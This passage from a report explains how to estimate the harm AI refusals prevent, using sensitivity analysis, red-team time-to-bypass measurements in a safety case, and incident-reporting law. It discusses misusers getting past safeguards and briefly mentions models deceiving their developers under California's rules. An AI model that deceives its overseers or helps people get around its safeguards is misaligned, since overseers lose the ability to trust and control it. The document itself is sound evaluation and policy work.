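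The formula equals n × (h₁ − h₀), where n counts only malicious people. With the middle values, 10% of them would have done harm with the model's help, and 5% did harm without it.

The earlier methods can support some of these ranges better than others. A log review can give a fairly precise estimate of the malicious share, and the hypothetical follow-up of refused people put the share of harm prevented at 62.5%. The 60 successful cases alone were of little use because they were consistent with any effectiveness from 0% to 96%.

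The bottom of the range is above zero only because the analyst assumed that refusals prevent at least 30% of the harm. If every refused fraudster could quickly find an equally good model, the answer would be zero. An analyst who can't rule that out should start the third range at zero and report 0 to 210.

### Which input matters most

The analyst can find the weakest input by varying the inputs one at a time, then calculating how much the estimate's full range would shrink if each were known exactly.

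| Input | Prevented harms as it varies, with the other two at their middle values | Full range if it were known to equal its middle value |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious people | 25 to 75 | 15 to 140 |
| Share who would have done harm | 25 to 100 | 15 to 105 |
| Share of harm prevented | 30 to 70 | 13 to 150 |

The share who would have done harm contributes most to the width of the estimate's range, because its highest value is four times its lowest. The ratio is three for the number of malicious people and about 2.3 for the share prevented.

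The range of 8 to 210 exaggerates the uncertainty, since reaching 210 requires all three inputs to take their highest values at once. A Monte Carlo simulation draws a random value for each input, multiplies them, and repeats this many thousands of times. If values near the middle of each input's range are the most likely and the probability falls steadily to zero at each end, 95% of the results lie between about 25 and 110, with a median of 55. If every value in each range is equally likely, 95% lie between about 18 and 143.

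Both simulations draw the three inputs independently, which may be wrong. If the inputs always rose and fell together, the first simulation would give about 13 to 164. It is more plausible that some inputs are high when others are low, which would make the range narrower. A strict definition of "malicious" gives fewer people, but a larger share of them would have done harm, and the most determined people are the most likely to find another tool. Simulation also can't correct a bad input. If only 1% of the malicious people would have done harm, the answer is about 5, which is below both simulated ranges and the original range of 8 to 210.

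The easiest way to improve the estimate is to review more of the logs. If reviewers checked a random 500 of the 5,000 people and found that 100 were malicious, the range for the first input would narrow to about 840 to 1,190. Multiplying the extremes would then give a range of 13 to 167, which is still very wide.

Better evidence on the second input would help more, but the provider can't safely get it by answering harmful requests at random. It could study people who got past the safeguards, although they may be more determined than the people it stopped.

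A follow-up study can avoid this problem. Suppose researchers find that the refused people committed 50 frauds anyway. If refusals prevented 30% of the harm, those 50 frauds are the remaining 70%, so refusals prevented about 21. If refusals prevented 70%, the 50 are the remaining 30%, and refusals prevented about 117. The analyst no longer needs the first two inputs, and the range of 21 to 117 is proportionally narrower than the range the analyst would get by knowing either input exactly. Of the data that someone could realistically collect, this count would narrow the estimate most. The count has to be complete, though, because finding only half of the frauds would halve the estimate.

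### How tests of safeguards become a risk estimate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low. It needs an estimate of the harm that remains despite refusals, and a cautious developer uses the worst plausible estimate rather than the middle one. In the fraud example, refused people still commit an estimated 50 frauds a year using the middle values, or 210 using the worst plausible ones. If the acceptable limit were 100 a year, only the middle estimate would fall within it.

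The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues concerns beginners attempting large-scale harm, such as building a weapon. Its main claim is that an assistant with safeguards adds no more than a set amount of risk. The developer supports this by arguing that only one route to harm could add that much, that the safeguards keep the risk from that route below the limit, and that the safeguards will stay in place.

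The second step needs numbers, and most of them come from expert judgement. Real-world data could replace or check several:

| Input | Source in the safety case | Possible real-world data |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Experts | Linked attempts in logs, plus an estimate of those missed |
| Damage per success | Experts | Losses in known cases |
| Time a person is willing to spend | Experts | Length of real attempts |
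| Chance of success without AI | Experts | Attempts made without AI |
| Chance of success with an unprotected model | Experts, using tests of the model's abilities | Very little that anyone could collect safely |
| Requests per day with an unprotected model | Experts, using the same tests | Attempts that met no refusals |
| Time needed to get past the safeguards | A red team (people hired to defeat them) | Time from first refusal to useful answer |

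Logs would work best for common crimes such as fraud. A provider might see no genuine attempts at a biological weapon in a year, so it would still have to rely on experts. Logs can also miss the later part of an attempt, because a person who leaves after three days may continue for months with another model.

For the last input, graders score each answer the red team obtains on a scale from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). If a tester does something that would earn a ban, the test continues, and the developer adds the time it would take to get a new account, which a second red team measures.

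Clymer and colleagues want testers who are better than beginners at defeating safeguards, and let these testers try the easiest requests first. The results should therefore underestimate how long a real beginner would need. Underestimating that time is sensible for a safety case, but it would bias an estimate of how many real attempts get through. That estimate requires tests that resemble ordinary misuse.

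An invented example shows how to convert time into risk. People make 100 attempts a year. A person with 60 useful answers has a 4% chance of success, and a person with fewer has no chance. An unprotected model provides two useful answers a day, so getting 60 takes 30 days. Testers need one extra day per answer to get past the safeguards, which brings the total to 90 days. Making the same progress without AI takes 150 days.

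| | Days needed | People who persist that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected model | 30 | 50 | 2 |
| Model with safeguards | 90 | 10 | 0.4 |
| No AI | 150 | 4 | 0.16 |

The safeguards prevent 1.6 successes a year, and the protected model adds 0.24 a year compared with no AI. If each success causes $10 million of damage, the added risk is $2.4 million a year. The published model replaces the sudden jump at 60 answers with curves that rise gradually, but the reasoning is the same.

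If misusers share a method that cuts the extra time to a quarter of a day per answer, they need 45 days in total. If 35 people persist that long, the added risk is about five times as high. The developer therefore has to keep testing after release. Clymer and colleagues also simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. With their example settings, risk took three months to pass the limit because each attempt takes a long time, so a developer that fixes problems within one month would have enough time.

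The model is much less suitable for harms that need only one or two answers, such as a fake bank website. It also assumes that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, and that people make the same requests in the same order whether or not the assistant refuses them. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, though they think each can be made conservative. They call the model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". That is fair, but if a developer writes down a number for each step, even an uncertain one, critics can dispute specific numbers.

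### What outsiders need to see

To check an estimate, outsiders need the formula and every input, with its range and source. They should be able to replace a number they doubt and see how the answer changes. Clymer and colleagues put an interactive version of their model online for this purpose. For the fraud estimate, a provider would also have to publish its definition of "malicious", the size of the reviewed sample, the reviewers' error rate, and how many refused people the researchers failed to trace.

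Incident reporting could supply some of the evidence. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) studied reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, health care and nuclear power. They recommend that governments and industry consider collecting near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. In a survey for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 70% to 91% of experts, depending on the type of risk, thought that disclosing incidents, near misses and security threats would reduce that risk.

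Near misses can greatly outnumber harms. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm, and another estimate of up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. Borrowing these ratios for AI would be a mistake. In the first invented example, multiplying the forty recorded cases by 300 gives 12,000 near misses, but the system stopped 7,600 people in World A and 100 in World B.

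Voluntary reports would not provide a reliable count either. The US aviation reporting system has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA, which doesn't regulate aviation, runs the system and removes identifying details. With some exceptions, the regulator can't use the reports to punish people. But a similar programme for railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. Wei and Heim suspect that competition between AI developers would also discourage voluntary reporting.

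Even with full participation, the number of reports partly reflects how willing people are to report. Individual accounts of near misses help people discover new ways around a safeguard, but estimating how well refusals work requires a total. Wei and Heim warn that a low reporting threshold can overwhelm a system with reports of little use. If every blocked request counted as a near miss, the provider in the earlier example would have to file 50,895 reports a day, nearly all about legitimate users. Reporting one reviewed total per quarter, with a few detailed cases, would be better.

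### What the law requires

In the published version of their study, Wei and Heim (2026) found that only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had incident reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI as of November 2025. New York has since finalised its own. Under the EU, California and New York rules, companies don't have to report a blocked attempt on its own.

| | European Union | California | New York |
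|---|---|---|---|
| What companies report | Serious incidents, including deaths, major cyber breaches and serious harm to health or property | Catastrophic harm, death or injury from stolen models or loss of control, and some deception by models | Almost the same as California |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
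| Blocked attempts | Only as background to a serious incident | Not included | Not included |

The EU column describes the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most advanced general-purpose models. The code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The Commission's power to enforce those duties began in August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The EU has delayed its rules for many "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category, until December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

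The code defines a near miss as a serious incident that could have happened but did not, which could include a refused request for ransomware. However, companies only have to report near misses that they can reasonably connect to a serious incident. For example, a developer whose model helped someone shut down a hospital's computers should report any related pattern of blocked attempts, but it would not have to report any attempts if the model had refused them all. Regulators would therefore learn about refusals mainly when a serious incident also occurred, which is the selection bias that makes public misuse datasets so hard to use.

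California's threshold is much higher. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An ordinary AI-assisted fraud would not qualify even if it succeeded. One category of incident does not require harm, but it covers a model deceiving its developer, not a person misusing the model. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments had limited some of the other categories to incidents that cause harm.

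New York's bill changed in a similar way. An earlier version, published by the New York State Senate, would have required companies to report a critical failure of their controls if it showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. These reports could have revealed some serious failures of refusals, though not how often refusals worked. The final law (New York State Senate, 2026) uses nearly the same definitions as California's and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

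California and New York exempt the individual reports from public records laws but will produce anonymised annual summaries, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York. If California's first summary contains no catastrophic misuse, that may be because the refusals worked extremely well or because nobody attempted any. New York's new AI office can add reporting requirements by regulation, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, so it could ask for yearly totals of refused attempts.

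### Signs of a faulty estimate

A reader can often find errors in an estimate without seeing any logs. These are the most common signs:

| Sign | Probable error | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The number of blocks jumps when a provider retunes its classifier | Treating a change in the classifier as a change in misuse | Too high or too low |
| A success rate has no denominator | Using recorded successes without knowing how many people tried | Impossible to interpret |
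| "Attacks blocked" equals all blocks | Counting false refusals as misuse | Too high |
| Ten rewordings count as ten prevented attempts | Confusing requests with attempts | Too high |
| An account that goes silent counts as harm prevented | Ignoring displacement | Too high |
| A total for all prevented harm uses only refused people | Leaving out people who never asked | Usually too low |
| A block rate from simple tests is applied to skilled misusers | Using tests that are easier to block than real attempts | Too high |
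| Refusals get credit for cases that also led to a police visit | Combining the effects of two measures | Usually too high |
| The comparison switches between "no AI" and "no refusals" | Mixing two different quantities | Too high or too low |
| The answer is a single number | Hiding the ranges of the inputs | Falsely precise |
| The lowest value is above zero, but nobody explains why | Assuming that refusals work in order to show that they do | Lower limit too high |
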